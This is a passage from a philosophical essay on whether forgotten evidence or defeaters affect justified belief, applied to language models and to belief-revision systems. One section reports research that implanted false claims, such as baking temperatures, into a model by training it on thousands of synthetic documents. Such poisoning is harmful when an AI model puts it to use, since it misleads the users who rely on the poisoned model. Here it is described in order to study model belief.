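The theories differ most clearly when a person forgets a defeater. Suppose that before the doctor made up her mind about the compound, a trusted colleague warned her that the trial's author had invented data in the past. She ignored the warning and believed the article. Ten years later she has forgotten both the article and the warning. Her belief was unjustified at first, and the only change since is that she has forgotten why she should have doubted it.

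Senor and Alexander Jackson both think her belief is still unjustified. Jackson's slogan is "garbage in, garbage out". Senor also argues that if forgetting good evidence doesn't make a belief less justified, forgetting a reason to doubt it shouldn't make it more justified. Fabrice Teroni adds that seeming to remember a claim explains why a person is inclined to believe it, but doesn't justify a belief that had a bad origin.

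Others, including Lackey, Feldman and McGrath, think the doctor can be justified in her belief once she has forgotten the warning. She no longer has any reason to give up the belief, and she may have good grounds for thinking she is usually careful. Lackey rejects the argument from symmetry because forgetting support and forgetting doubt can have different effects. Someone who forgets her evidence may have other support for the belief, but forgetting a doubt may leave her with nothing that counts against it.

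Dogramaci describes the choice as a dilemma, using the example of Joe, a coffee addict who convinced himself by wishful thinking that coffee is good for his health. Joe has since forgotten how he came to believe this. If his belief is now rational, he has laundered it by forgetting its origin. If it is irrational, he must either keep an irrational belief or change it without any reason to do so.

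Even new evidence may not completely remove the effect of Joe's wishful thinking. Suppose he puts the odds that coffee is healthy at 9 to 1, while a more careful person starts at even odds. Both then see a study that should make anyone divide their odds by four. The careful person ends up at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. Joe responds to the study correctly too, but he ends up at 9 to 4, or about 69 per cent, because wishful thinking had raised his starting odds.

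Dogramaci notes that many philosophers on both sides rely on intuition and offer no argument. Goldman is an externalist and Huemer an internalist, but both think that a belief like Joe's remains unjustified, so the two sides don't correspond to externalism and internalism.

To get past this disagreement, Dogramaci asks why people call beliefs irrational. He thinks the main purpose is to make testimony more trustworthy by discouraging bad ways of forming beliefs. Calling Joe's belief irrational would not help him avoid wishful thinking in future, because he can't connect the belief with it. If someone told him how he had formed the belief, he would learn that it was unreliable, and calling it irrational would add nothing. Dogramaci also argues that criticising Joe wouldn't make anyone else more reliable, and concludes that Joe's belief is rational.

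This depends on Dogramaci's unusual assumption that if calling a belief irrational serves no purpose, the word doesn't correctly apply to it. He acknowledges that the argument is neither deductively valid nor inductively strong in the ordinary sense, but thinks people probably adopted a concept of rationality that fits its purpose. Someone who doubts this could accept that criticising Joe is pointless and still think his belief is irrational.

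A person can be reasonable in holding a belief even when others shouldn't trust what she tells them about it. Dogramaci thinks Joe's belief is rational but agrees that Joe is an unreliable source on coffee. Similarly, the doctor may have no reason to change her mind, but a colleague who remembers the warning has a good reason not to rely on her.

### Three dilemmas for preservationism

Frise argues that preservationism is either false or much less useful than its defenders think. In one argument, he imagines that Smith formed a justified belief several weeks ago and has since forgotten his evidence for it. An exact mental duplicate of Smith then comes into existence, with the same beliefs and apparent memories. The duplicate has no past, so preservationism can't explain how his belief could be justified. If it is unjustified, only one of two people with identical minds has a justified belief,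 although neither has made a mistake. If it is justified, something other than preservation must explain why, and that explanation might also work for Smith.

A preservationist could reply that the theory describes one way for a belief to be justified, and there may be others. Some reliabilists have adapted their theories to cover people in the duplicate's position. Frise accepts that this is possible but thinks it makes the account too complicated. He points out that Conee and Feldman's view can explain both cases with one idea, a disposition to recall something as known. This simplicity supports their view only if the view can also explain McGrath's telephone number example.

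Another of Frise's arguments concerns Brown, who learns a fact from a history textbook, forgets that she learned it there, and later discovers that most of the book is false. If the discovery removes her justification, she can't notice the loss. A woman who learned the same fact from a different book, and made the same discovery about Brown's textbook, would keep hers. If the discovery doesn't remove Brown's justification, she keeps it only because she has forgotten where she learned the fact.

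Frise's remaining argument is about failing to remember. Suppose three people once learned from a good source that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and all still believe it. When asked for the capital, one remembers it immediately, one remembers it only faintly, and one can't think of it at all. Frise argues that the person who remembers it faintly is less justified than the one who remembers it immediately. Psychologists have found that people are more confident in what they recall easily, and that ease of recall is generally a good guide to accuracy.

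According to preservationism, the person who can't think of the answer still has a justified belief stored in memory. If failing to recall it makes no difference, he is as justified as the person who remembered immediately, and therefore better justified than the one with the faint memory, which is hard to accept. If failing to recall it does reduce his justification, preservationists have to explain why. Frise thinks the best explanation is that justification from memory requires a disposition to recall, but this view brings preservationists close to Conee and Feldman's simpler one.

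Preservationists might say instead that remembering the answer immediately gives a person extra justification. Frise objects that merely recalling a belief that falls just short of knowledge could then turn it into knowledge. Many preservationists also deny that recalling something can add justification beyond what memory has preserved, so they would have to change their view to give this reply.

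### Memories that people rebuild

All of this assumes that memory stores beliefs and later returns them. In *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, Christensen and Kornblith (1997) argue that this "Hall of Records" picture conflicts with psychology. People's interests and other beliefs affect what they take in, what they keep and what they retrieve. A memory often survives because it fits with the person's other beliefs.

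Christensen and Kornblith illustrate the consequences with two people, Sophie and Sam, who believe that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus. Both came to believe this for good reasons that they have since forgotten. Sophie still remembers it because it fits with what she learned in an excellent course on Viking society. Sam remembers it only because it fits with the claims of a crackpot book that he trusts completely. The book credits the Vikings with inventing the light bulb but doesn't mention who reached America first.

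Christensen and Kornblith think that Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's is not. If they are right, a good origin and unbroken retention aren't enough to justify a belief, because the beliefs that keep it in memory also matter. A preservationist could say that Sam's belief is prima facie justified but that his other beliefs defeat it. Christensen and Kornblith reply that nothing defeats it, since mistakes about light bulbs give no reason to doubt that the Vikings came first or that Sam's memory works well. One could also question their verdict on Sam. The crackpot book explains why he still has the belief, but it isn't his reason for it. Similarly, a silly rhyme can help someone remember a true date without making the belief unjustified.

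Matthen argues that memory stores a trace from which a person constructs a belief, not the belief itself. He once believed that Rob Feenie was the executive chef at Lumière, a restaurant in Vancouver. When a friend told him that someone else now had the job, he came to believe that Feenie used to be the chef there. He had forgotten nothing, but what his memory had stored now led to a different belief.

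Many beliefs need this kind of updating. Someone who learned decades ago that the capital of West Germany was Bonn can't use that fact today without considering what has changed since. The doctor may have learned that the compound was the best treatment available. To believe it still is, she has to assume that nobody has developed a better one since, and the article could not have justified that assumption.

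Memories of events can also contain things the person never saw. Matthen quotes Sigmund Freud's description of a childhood memory in which Freud sees himself playing in a meadow with two other children. Freud can't have seen this scene at the time, because he was in it. But Matthen accepts that his own account may be only a small correction to Burge's view. A person can still be justified in using what she remembers without first showing that her memory is reliable, as long as she has whatever information she needs to bring it up to date.

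Kourken Michaelian argues that reconstructive memory can be reliable, because although it often produces new content, that content is usually accurate. If he is right, a reliabilist theory implies that memory can create justification, which anti-generativism denies. Preservationism in Frise's sense could still be true, but it would explain fewer cases, because it applies only to beliefs that people already had and kept.

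Reconstruction may also weaken Goldman's verdict on the tabloid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later argument by Frise that a person can have an unjustified belief in memory and also reconstruct the same claim through a generally reliable process. A reliabilist would then have to accept that the belief has become justified.

The evidence for reconstruction is clearest for episodic memory, the memory of events. Sally and the doctor have kept semantic memory, and Teroni has suggested that semantic memory may only preserve justification, while episodic memory can create it. Preservationism would then still hold for its most important cases, the facts that people still believe after forgetting how they learned them.

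The table below shows what each view implies if the person has no other evidence and has learned nothing new. In the last column, she had a reason to doubt the claim when she formed the belief.

| View | Good evidence forgotten | Bad evidence forgotten | Reason to doubt forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservationism alone | Justified | Left open | Left open |
| Preservationism with anti-generativism | Justified | Not justified | Not justified, according to most defenders |
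| Goldman's reliabilism | Justified | Not justified | Not justified |
| Justification from seeming to remember | Justified if she seems to remember it | Justified if she seems to remember it | Justified if she seems to remember it |
| Epistemic conservatism | Justified | Justified | Justified |
| Time-slice theories in general | Depends on her present state | Same answer if her present state is the same | Same answer if her present state is the same |

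## Can a model's claims inherit justification in the same way?

Under preservationism, the doctor is still justified in believing that the compound protects the kidneys after she has forgotten the article. A language model may have learned the same claim from the same article. Preservationism would cover the model too only if the model formed a belief that was justified at the time, still has that belief, and has kept it through something like memory.

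There are two ways to apply these conditions. One treats the model as a rememberer, like the doctor, so the model itself must have been justified when it took in the claim. The other treats it as a record, like a library, so only the people who wrote the training text need to have been justified, and the weights carry those writers' justification to whoever reads the answer.

### Whether a model has beliefs

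Only something with beliefs can remember, and experts disagree about whether models have beliefs. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers, whether language models know things, which on most definitions requires belief. Among the philosophers, 54 per cent said no for the models of the time and 11 per cent said yes. Asked whether models could know things in theory, 33 per cent said no and 24 per cent said yes. Among the computer scientists, 34 per cent said that the models of the time knew things and 31 per cent said that they didn't.

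The answer depends partly on how much consistency a belief requires. When Fierro and colleagues questioned a small Llama model, it answered that platypuses are mammals, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. On a strict definition of knowledge, this contradiction means the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals, though on a looser one it does.

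Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, deny that models have beliefs or justification. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, are more open to the idea. They appeal to interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Models can apparently invent a name for a new thing and refer to it by that name, although nobody used the name that way in the training text. Lederman and Mahowald think beliefs and intentions would explain this more simply than copying.

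Preservationism may need only a modest kind of belief, a claim the model uses in many tasks and doesn't drop when challenged. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested for this by training a large Llama model on false claims, one at a time. For one claim, they generated 40,000 documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They then gave the model indirect tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and had another model argue with it. The model usually relied on plausible false claims in these tasks and defended them in the argument. Telling it that it had just learned something false made little difference.

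Absurd claims were less stable. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the model used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A claim about a kidney drug is much closer to the cake example. For claims of that kind, a model can have something that functions much like a belief, whether or not philosophers decide to call it one.

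### The model as a rememberer

The doctor was justified at the start because she trusted a reputable journal, but it is hard to find anything similar in training. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents so that, in different versions, the people and institutions mentioned were well known, invented or missing. This did not affect how well the model absorbed the documents' false claims. It mattered much more that they stated the claims directly and agreed with each other.

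The experiment with made-up source tags showed that a model can learn more from a reliable source, but the effect was small. Fierro and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's internal numbers separate reliable from unreliable training text. In the main version of the tag experiment, a probe could not recover the tags, so the model would have failed that check even though the tags had influenced what it learned.

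Models do seem to resist some claims because of their content. The lower the probability a model assigned to a false claim beforehand, the harder it was for Slocum and colleagues to implant it. The doctor would also hesitate over an article that contradicted everything she knew about kidneys. But checking a claim's plausibility can't distinguish Sally's two newspapers, because the claim that broccoli is healthy is equally plausible in both.

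A defender of the rememberer view might reply that models, like people on Burge's account, are entitled to believe what others say, and so could be justified in accepting any claim they have no reason to doubt. However, this entitlement seems to suit someone who would notice a reason for doubt and respond to it. In training, a warning about an article is more text for the model to predict, and it may or may not weaken what the model learns from the article.

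It is also unclear when the model forms its belief. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a model typically came to believe a false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so no single document convinced it. A preservationist could say that the belief begins at the end of training. But by then the model has learned from sources of every quality, and we can only assess whether training as a whole is a good way to form beliefs.

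The remaining conditions are easier to meet. During training, a model partly forgets a fact between one text that states it and the next, which is more like relearning something every few months than remembering it. But once training ends, the weights stay fixed, which makes them more stable than any human memory.

Longworth's *Preserving Reasons* (2021) describes a natural view of memory on which a person retains a belief much as curtains retain their colour. The person doesn't form the belief again each day, so needs no new reason for it. This requires the believer to be the same one throughout, because one pair of curtains can't pass its scarlet to another. Longworth doesn't discuss language models, but a trained model with fixed weights fits his description fairly well. Copies are more puzzling, because a company may run the same weights on thousands of machines. If each copy is a separate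 believer, it has beliefs it never formed, like Frise's duplicate of Smith.

However well the model retains a claim, this can't make up for the lack of justification at the start.

### The model as a record

Treating the model as a record, like a library, avoids these difficulties because a library doesn't have to believe its books. Lederman and Mahowald apply this idea to meaning. Suppose a loose page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet because a causal chain connects it to what the biographer wrote. They argue that even a sentence nobody has written before can get its meaning this way. For example, a simple program that swaps names at random might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it has meaning because the program kept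 the grammar and took the name from human writing.

Justification is easier to lose. The biographer had good reasons for her statement about Shakespeare, but they don't support the statement about Obama. A language model can make subtler changes of the same kind. If the doctor's article reported a benefit only in patients without diabetes, a model might state that the compound protects the kidneys of patients in general. The article's evidence didn't support that broader claim, so the model can't have inherited a justification for it from the authors. The record view works best when an author was justified in making a claim and the model repeats it without changing its meaning.

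Ted Mark has proposed a variant that could cover new sentences. In an abstract in a UC Irvine epistemology booklet (2026), he treats a model's output as an indirect report of what some speaker would say in response to the prompt. One of his conditions for believing the output is that this speaker is an authority on the subject. She needn't have said the sentence before, but the output must match what she would say.

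Even when a model repeats a claim faithfully, the author's reasons still have to reach the reader. Longworth concludes that testimony can't preserve reasons in the same way memory does. Memory keeps a belief within one person, while testimony has to pass it to another.

He discusses a case by David James Barnett in which Sherlock and Clouseau make unrelated claims. Sherlock is reliable and has good reasons for his claim, while Clouseau is unreliable and has none. The hearer believes both, and nothing she knows favours either man. According to transmissivism, a speaker's reasons can justify a hearer's belief even if the hearer doesn't have those reasons herself. Her belief in Sherlock's claim would then be justified, but her belief in Clouseau's would not. Barnett objects that she could then be justified in believing Sherlock while doubting Clouseau, which would be irrational because she has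 no reason to treat them differently.

Longworth defends a different view, on which the hearer can gain Sherlock's reasons by accepting what he says, and so has a better reason to believe him. But she gets this reason only once she has formed the belief, and it seems that a person should have reasons before forming one. Longworth replies that if this were required, then given some other plausible assumptions, she could know a fact only by first knowing another fact as a reason for it, and another before that, without end. He leaves the question open.

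He also suggests that the hearer's new reason might be the fact itself. If she knows that the compound protects the kidneys, that fact gives her a reason to believe it does, even if she has forgotten the evidence. This would help the doctor, but it requires that someone knew the fact and passed it on. An author can do that in a book, but it is less clear that she is still telling the reader anything when a model has merged her writing with many other texts.

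Barnett's case closely resembles a conversation with a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot repeats one claim from a careful trial and another from a misleading brochure, both in the same confident tone. Even if the trial's researchers have somehow passed on their reasons, the user can't tell from the two answers which claim has good reasons behind it.

### Whether reliable training is enough

A reliabilist can avoid many of these problems. If training turns mostly sound text into mostly true answers, the answers come from a reliable process, and nobody has to remember the sources. Training starts from text rather than from beliefs the model already has, so most of the beliefs it produces must be true, which is a stricter standard than the one Goldman sets for memory.

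Suppose a model learns 1,000 claims about drugs equally well, all worded in the same way. Careful trials supplied 800 of them, and 95 per cent of those are true. Brochures supplied the other 200, and 40 per cent of those are true. The model then has 760 true claims from the trials and 80 from the brochures. A reliabilist could call it reliable, because 84 per cent of its claims are true.

Training might even improve on its text if true claims tended to win out over false ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with maths problems. He trained models from scratch on text with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. In some runs the errors were random, and in others they followed a consistent false rule. He then measured how strongly each model favoured the correct solution:

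share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of the possible wrong solutions)

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text should score about 50 per cent. Krestnikov compared the correct solution with all the possible errors combined, because comparing it with just one can be misleading. If a model divides its probability of error among ten different errors, the correct solution will be more probable than any one of them, even if the model is no more likely to be right than wrong.

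| Model size (weights) | Random errors | One false rule | No errors in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 97.9% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% | 98.1% |
| 2.16 billion | 54.5% | 50.7% | 96.4% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% | 99.0% |

Correct solutions had a small advantage over random errors but generally none over a consistent false rule. The one exception was a rule that affected only the first multiplication in a problem, and Krestnikov can't fully explain the slight advantage correct solutions had over it. Smaller models also failed to prefer the original version of Wikipedia paragraphs when Krestnikov had changed names consistently, turning every "France" into "Japan", for example. Frequency mattered more than truth, since the model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of comparisons when a consistent false rule supplied 60 per cent of the solutions.

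If the same holds for ordinary text, brochures would lose a little influence if their mistakes differed, but none if they all exaggerated in the same way. Reviews that repeat a fraudulent trial also agree with each other, so their shared error could also keep its influence. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are much larger and learn from text with many more clues about its quality.

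Reliabilists also have to decide which process to assess. The process behind the model's brochure claims could be described as "training on drug literature", which is right 84 per cent of the time, or "training on brochures", which is right 40 per cent of the time. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Goldman uses the narrower description for Sally, judging her belief by the newspaper she read, not by everything people read. The same approach would make the model's brochure claims unjustified.

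The two kinds of claim may look the same inside the model. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on a smaller Llama model to separate implanted false claims from true ones. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones. Sally is in a similar position with her two newspapers.

### Correction inherited from the past

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, proposes choosing between descriptions of a process by asking how errors get corrected. Suppose a laboratory instrument gives the reading "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If the instrument has drifted, technicians can discover this by testing it against a known standard. A language model might produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in lab reports. The sentence might still be true, but nothing about this sample influenced it.

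Reynolds distinguishes inherited correction from live correction. Generations of doctors and scientists have measured, argued and thrown out mistakes, which made the text they left behind more accurate. A model trained on that text can benefit from their corrections without making any itself. Live correction requires a way for a newly discovered error to change what the system produces now. Once training ends, the weights alone don't provide this. A search tool, a program that runs code the model writes or a human reviewer can, as long as the check doesn't repeat the model's own mistake and somebody or something acts on the result.

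Inherited correction helps only if the original corrections aimed at the truth. Reynolds gives the example of propaganda, whose writers also revise their work in response to feedback, but mainly to please their party or persuade their audience. Propaganda can shape a model as strongly as scientific literature does. Drug brochures could have the same problem if their writers changed whatever failed to sell the drug. This requirement improves on the record view because it explains why coming from human writing isn't enough to justify a claim.

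It also gives reliabilists a better description of the process. They can ask how well people have corrected the literature on a particular subject, instead of how accurate the whole corpus is. A model may inherit a great deal of correction about a compound that many teams have tested, but little about one with a single trial and a few reviews that repeat it.

Reynolds predicts that training will preserve the general features of a practice better than its sources, provenance and defeaters. A model should learn what a medical finding sounds like and which findings are common, but often get quotations, identifiers and author lists wrong. The references to real papers in Topaz and colleagues' study fit this prediction well, since the journal was usually right and the author list often wrong. Reynolds allows that some details survive, as they do in references to famous papers. The larger theory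 still needs testing on real systems, since Reynolds has so far tried the analysis only on simulated data.

If the prediction is right, preservationism has a further problem. Training may keep a claim but lose the warnings that came with it, which would leave the model like the doctor who forgot her colleague's warning. The doctor may at least have grounds for thinking she is usually careful, but this is harder to say of a model, which never chose which texts to trust.

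### Access to the grounds

Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that models lack access to the reasons for what they state. Hila distinguishes reliable belief from reflective knowledge, in which a person understands why a claim is true. An engineer who doesn't know a proof of Pythagoras's theorem can still use it safely because other people have worked through one. On this view, models reliably pass on what people have reasoned out, and a model's claims are only as good as the text it learned from.

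This standard, applied strictly, would count against the doctor too, since she has forgotten the article and can't say what the evidence was. Hila accepts that people have to take most of their beliefs from others, and asks them to judge how reliable their sources are when they can't check the reasons themselves. The doctor can still do some of this because she knows which journals she reads and how carefully she reads them, but a model has no comparable memory of the texts it was trained on.

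The argument is weakest for mathematics. If a model writes out a proof and a program checks it, the proof justifies the theorem, regardless of where the model learned it. But if the claim is that a drug protects the kidneys, the original grounds were measurements of patients, and a model's explanation of how the drug works can't replace them, however plausible it is.

Fierro and colleagues describe a less demanding test. A model's claim could count as justified if researchers can trace it to a training document that clearly states it, or if the model can derive it by sound reasoning. The model wouldn't need access to the document. But a document that clearly states a claim may still be unreliable, so someone would still have to judge the source.

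A user who can't trace a model's claim to its source has to rely on her own reasons for trusting the model, such as how often it has answered similar questions correctly. A good record on common blood-pressure drugs gives her some reason to believe its next answer about one of them, but much less reason to believe its answer about a compound that only one team has tested.

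## What should a believer do when a forgotten source is discredited?

News that a source was bad is an undercutting defeater, but the doctor can't apply it to her belief about the compound because she has forgotten the article and can't connect the news to that belief.

It is debatable whether a retraction that she can't connect with her belief defeats it at all. Senor (1993), in *Internalistic Foundationalism and the Justification of Memory Belief*, describes two ways to defeat a belief from memory: evidence that the belief is false, or a reason to think that memory is unreliable in the circumstances. The retraction provides neither, since it doesn't count against the compound and the doctor's memory has accurately preserved what the article claimed.

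Pollock's view, as Senor reports it, is stricter still, because it allows only something a person currently has in mind to defeat a belief. If the doctor read the notice last month but isn't thinking of it as she writes a prescription, she has no defeater, even if she could easily recall it. Senor finds this far too restrictive. But a broader rule that counted everything she could recall with some effort wouldn't help here either, because she couldn't recall the forgotten article however hard she tried.

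A colleague who knows where she got the belief can see that it has lost its support, but the doctor has to decide what to do without knowing where the belief came from.

### Karen's aptitude report

In *Change in View* (1986), Harman illustrated this problem with the example of Karen, who forms beliefs about her abilities from an aptitude test report, later learns that the report was mistaken, and keeps the beliefs.

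To see why she might, suppose the report credits Karen with a talent for music. She once did badly in a music course, so she concludes that she must not have worked hard enough and signs up for another. Then the testing office tells her that it sent her someone else's results. By now her beliefs fit together well, because her supposed talent makes the new course worth taking and her supposed laziness explains the old grade.

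Harman compared two theories of what Karen should do. On the foundations theory, people should keep track of their reasons and drop any belief that no longer has an adequate one. Unless Karen has other evidence of her musical talent, she should stop believing in it, and then stop believing that laziness explains her grade. On the coherence theory, she should drop a belief only if she positively believes that her reasons for it were no good. If she knows she believes she is musical only because of the report, she should stop believing it. But if she has lost track of why she thinks she was lazy, she may go on thinking so.

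That leftover belief could undo the correction. *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View* (Harman, Bienkowski and colleagues, 1987) lists basic principles of reasoning, including a rule against giving up beliefs that you can immediately infer again. If Karen gives up the belief that she has talent but still believes that only laziness held her back, she may soon infer that she has some talent. To correct herself properly, she has to find both beliefs, and she can recognise the one about laziness only if she remembers how she reached it.

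Harman preferred the coherence theory because people can't keep the evidence for all their beliefs without cluttering their minds. He defended epistemic conservatism for the same reason. G. E. Moore had earlier remarked that we know many things for which we must once have had evidence, although we no longer know what it was. The foundations theory would require people to give up most of these beliefs.

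Harman also cited the debriefing experiments as support. In these, people kept beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was worthless. In his view, they hadn't kept track of which beliefs rested on which, so they couldn't tell what the news undermined. Johnson (1988), in *Gilbert Harman Change in View*, questions whether Karen is a good example and how experimenters could rule out other explanations. Perhaps she notices the experimenter fidgeting and decides that the debriefing is the lie. That seems unlikely to explain the main results, since Ross and colleagues' participants accepted what the experimenters told them. But they also remembered the test, so at most they had lost track of which other beliefs it had shaped.

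### Whether forgetting leaves only two choices

Feldman (1989) objects that Harman's two theories leave out the obvious possibility that people lose their original justification for a belief and acquire a new one, as they often do. Feldman didn't remember how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had corrected him lately when he mentioned the governor. That gave him a new reason to believe it.

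This reason isn't available for every belief. Suppose Feldman believes it will be sunny next Sunday, when his family plans a picnic. He has no forecast and no grounds for thinking his beliefs about next week's weather are usually right. Feldman thinks this belief is unjustified, but on Harman's theory he could keep it because nothing positively undermines it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* describes a similar objection from David Christensen. He believes that India has more people than the United States, but has forgotten where he learned it. He also imagines tossing a coin that lands out of sight and deciding to believe that it came up tails. He can't cite grounds for either belief, but only the one about India is reasonable to keep. Christensen explains the difference by what else he believes. He thinks he learned about India from a reliable source, and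 nobody in his family has ever contradicted him, though they often talk about both countries.

Hamid Vahid replies that the coin is a poor comparison because its owner never had any evidence to forget. He adds that Christensen hasn't really forgotten his evidence about India either, because he still knows it came from a reliable source and has forgotten only which one.

That may be enough for most purposes, but not when a source turns out to be bad. The doctor may likewise believe that she learned about the compound from some good journal. If she hears that one article in a good journal was fraudulent, she can't tell from this general belief whether it was the article she relied on. Feldman's kind of reason has the same weakness. The compound may be an exception even if the doctor's record on kidney drugs is excellent.

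Harman's point about clutter is harder to dismiss, because nobody can remember the source of everything. Peter Gärdenfors, who also favoured the coherence theory, wrote in 1990 that "It is intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". He thought this burden far outweighed the benefits, since people don't often have to withdraw a justification. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) quotes this and notes that Gärdenfors didn't estimate the size of the burden.

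The benefits of keeping track of a source depend on how much its failure would matter, as well as how often it fails. A single failure can matter a great deal, as it did with COOPERATE. It would be foolish for the doctor to memorise where she learned the capital of Australia, but much less foolish to keep a note of why she prescribes each drug, which she could do on paper.

### Programs that remember their reasons

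Computer scientists had already built programs that did what Harman thought people couldn't. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which works alongside a larger reasoning program and records the reasons for each of that program's beliefs. He later preferred the name "reason maintenance system", because the system doesn't check whether those beliefs are true.

Each belief is either "in", meaning the program currently accepts it, or "out". A reason for a belief consists of two lists of beliefs, an inlist and an outlist. The program must accept the belief if everything on the inlist is in and everything on the outlist is out. An undercutting defeater fits naturally on the outlist.

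Suppose the doctor keeps three of her beliefs in such a program:

| Belief | Inlist | Outlist |
|---|---|---|
| The article is reliable | (empty) | The journal has retracted the article |
| The compound protects the kidneys | The article is reliable | (empty) |
| This patient should take the compound | The compound protects the kidneys | (empty) |

At first nobody has entered a retraction, so the article counts as reliable and all three beliefs are in. When someone enters the retraction, the belief that the article is reliable loses its reason and goes out. That leaves the belief about the compound without a reason, so it goes out too, followed by the belief about the patient. The doctor doesn't have to notice that the retraction affects a prescription three steps away.

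Suppose she had also recorded an independent trial as a second reason for believing in the compound. The retraction would still remove her trust in the article, but the other two beliefs would stay in. The program withdraws a belief only when its last working reason fails. It also keeps a record of the failed reason, so if the journal reversed its decision, it could restore the belief without anyone rereading the article.

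The program also doesn't allow circular support. Every belief that is in must have a chain of reasons that doesn't lead back to itself. If Karen's talent and her laziness supported only each other once the report was gone, both would go out.

All of this depends on what people have entered. As Doyle stresses, the program cannot interpret its beliefs, and someone has to tell it even which of them amount to a contradiction. It also allows a belief with both lists empty, which it treats as a basic assumption. If the doctor entered the claim about the compound ten years late, after forgetting the article, she might have to enter it this way, and the retraction would then have no effect on it.

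Doyle also shows that such a program could follow Harman's advice. Each belief would have an empty inlist and a single item on its outlist, "someone has directly challenged this belief". The belief would stay in until a challenge arrived, whatever happened to its original grounds. A new trial showing that the compound harms the kidneys would count as a challenge, but the retraction of an article that the program didn't connect with the compound would not.

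This reply weakens the contrast between Harman's two theories, since a believer can store reasons and still decide how much to rely on them. Doyle accepts that his original program was a poor model of human psychology, but points out that most of its users wanted a useful tool. People might well prefer a program that revises beliefs better than they do. A separate problem for language models is whether anyone can attach records of reasons to claims learned in training.

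### Revising beliefs without storing reasons

A rival approach, AGM, does not use the records. It is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls it the dominant theory of belief revision. AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences and everything that follows logically from them.

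Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, illustrates the problem with an example. Suppose you believe that all European swans are white, that the bird in the trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden and that Sweden is in Europe. It follows that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. You have to give up at least one of the four beliefs, and logic doesn't determine which. The guiding idea of the AGM theory of belief revision is to change as little as possible, because information is valuable.

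The theory describes three kinds of change. Expansion adds a belief, and contraction removes one without replacing it. Revision adds a belief that conflicts with the old ones and removes enough of them to restore consistency. The bird example requires revision, while a retraction requires contraction. Gärdenfors's *The dynamics of belief systems* (1992) gives a similar example of contraction, in which someone discovers that a measuring instrument is faulty and has to give up beliefs that relied on it.

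In this model, the doctor removes one of her three beliefs, that the article is reliable. The other two don't imply this, so she can keep both without contradiction, and the idea of minimal change seems to favour keeping them. Their history makes no difference, because a set of sentences doesn't include it. As Gärdenfors notes, the model allows a person to accept a sentence without having any justification for it.

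Gärdenfors had an answer to this. In AGM, beliefs also differ in how entrenched they are, meaning how reluctant the person would be to give them up, and this ordering can contain some information about reasons. In his example, you believe that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and therefore that Oscar is wearing his hat. You then give up the belief about rain. Whether you should keep the one about the hat depends on which of these you hold more firmly:

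- Either it is raining or Oscar isn't wearing his hat.
- Either it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat.

If Oscar wears a hat only because of rain, you will hold more firmly to the belief that he wears it only when it rains than to the belief that he is wearing it now, so you will give up the second belief when you stop believing that it is raining. If he wears the hat in all weathers, you will keep that belief.

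So an ordering of beliefs can sometimes replace a stored reason. But to get the ordering right, the doctor would need to know that her belief about the compound depended on the article. If she has forgotten that, she has no grounds for ranking the sentences in a way that would lead her to drop the belief.

Doyle finds a further problem when a belief has more than one reason. Gärdenfors discusses a definition on which one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second. Suppose two equally entrenched trials each support a belief about the compound. If either trial is given up, the belief survives because the other still supports it, so by this definition neither trial was a reason for the belief. Gärdenfors regarded the definition as imperfect and hoped for a better one.

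Storing reasons may not take more computation than AGM revision. For reasons without an outlist, the time Doyle's program needs grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. Reasons with an outlist can take exponentially long, but so can AGM revision, even if the ordering never changes. In practice the ordering would have to change whenever the person learned something new about which beliefs support which. If it contained all the information in the reasons, updating it should take about as much computation as updating them. Doyle was defending his own invention, and he admits that he can't analyse precisely how much computation changing the ordering takes. But he does show that Gärdenfors assumed how much computation the two approaches need instead of comparing them.

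Some versions of the theory start from a smaller set of basic beliefs, called a base, and derive the rest. If the base contains "the article is reliable" and "if it is reliable, the compound protects the kidneys", removing the first belief also removes the conclusion that the compound protects the kidneys. A base therefore keeps some of the information about how beliefs support one another that the full set of beliefs leaves out. But this works only while the belief about the compound is derived. Once the doctor has forgotten the article, that belief has to go into the base on its own, where it looks like any other basic belief.

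Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, go further than Doyle and argue that a theory of belief revision cannot work if it uses only a person's beliefs and the logical relations between them. It must also consider the arguments that support the beliefs and how those arguments can fail. This seems right for discredited sources. Two doctors can believe the same things about a compound, one because of a fraudulent article and the other because of a sound one, and the retraction of the fraudulent article should change only the first doctor's mind.

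### The missing source in numbers

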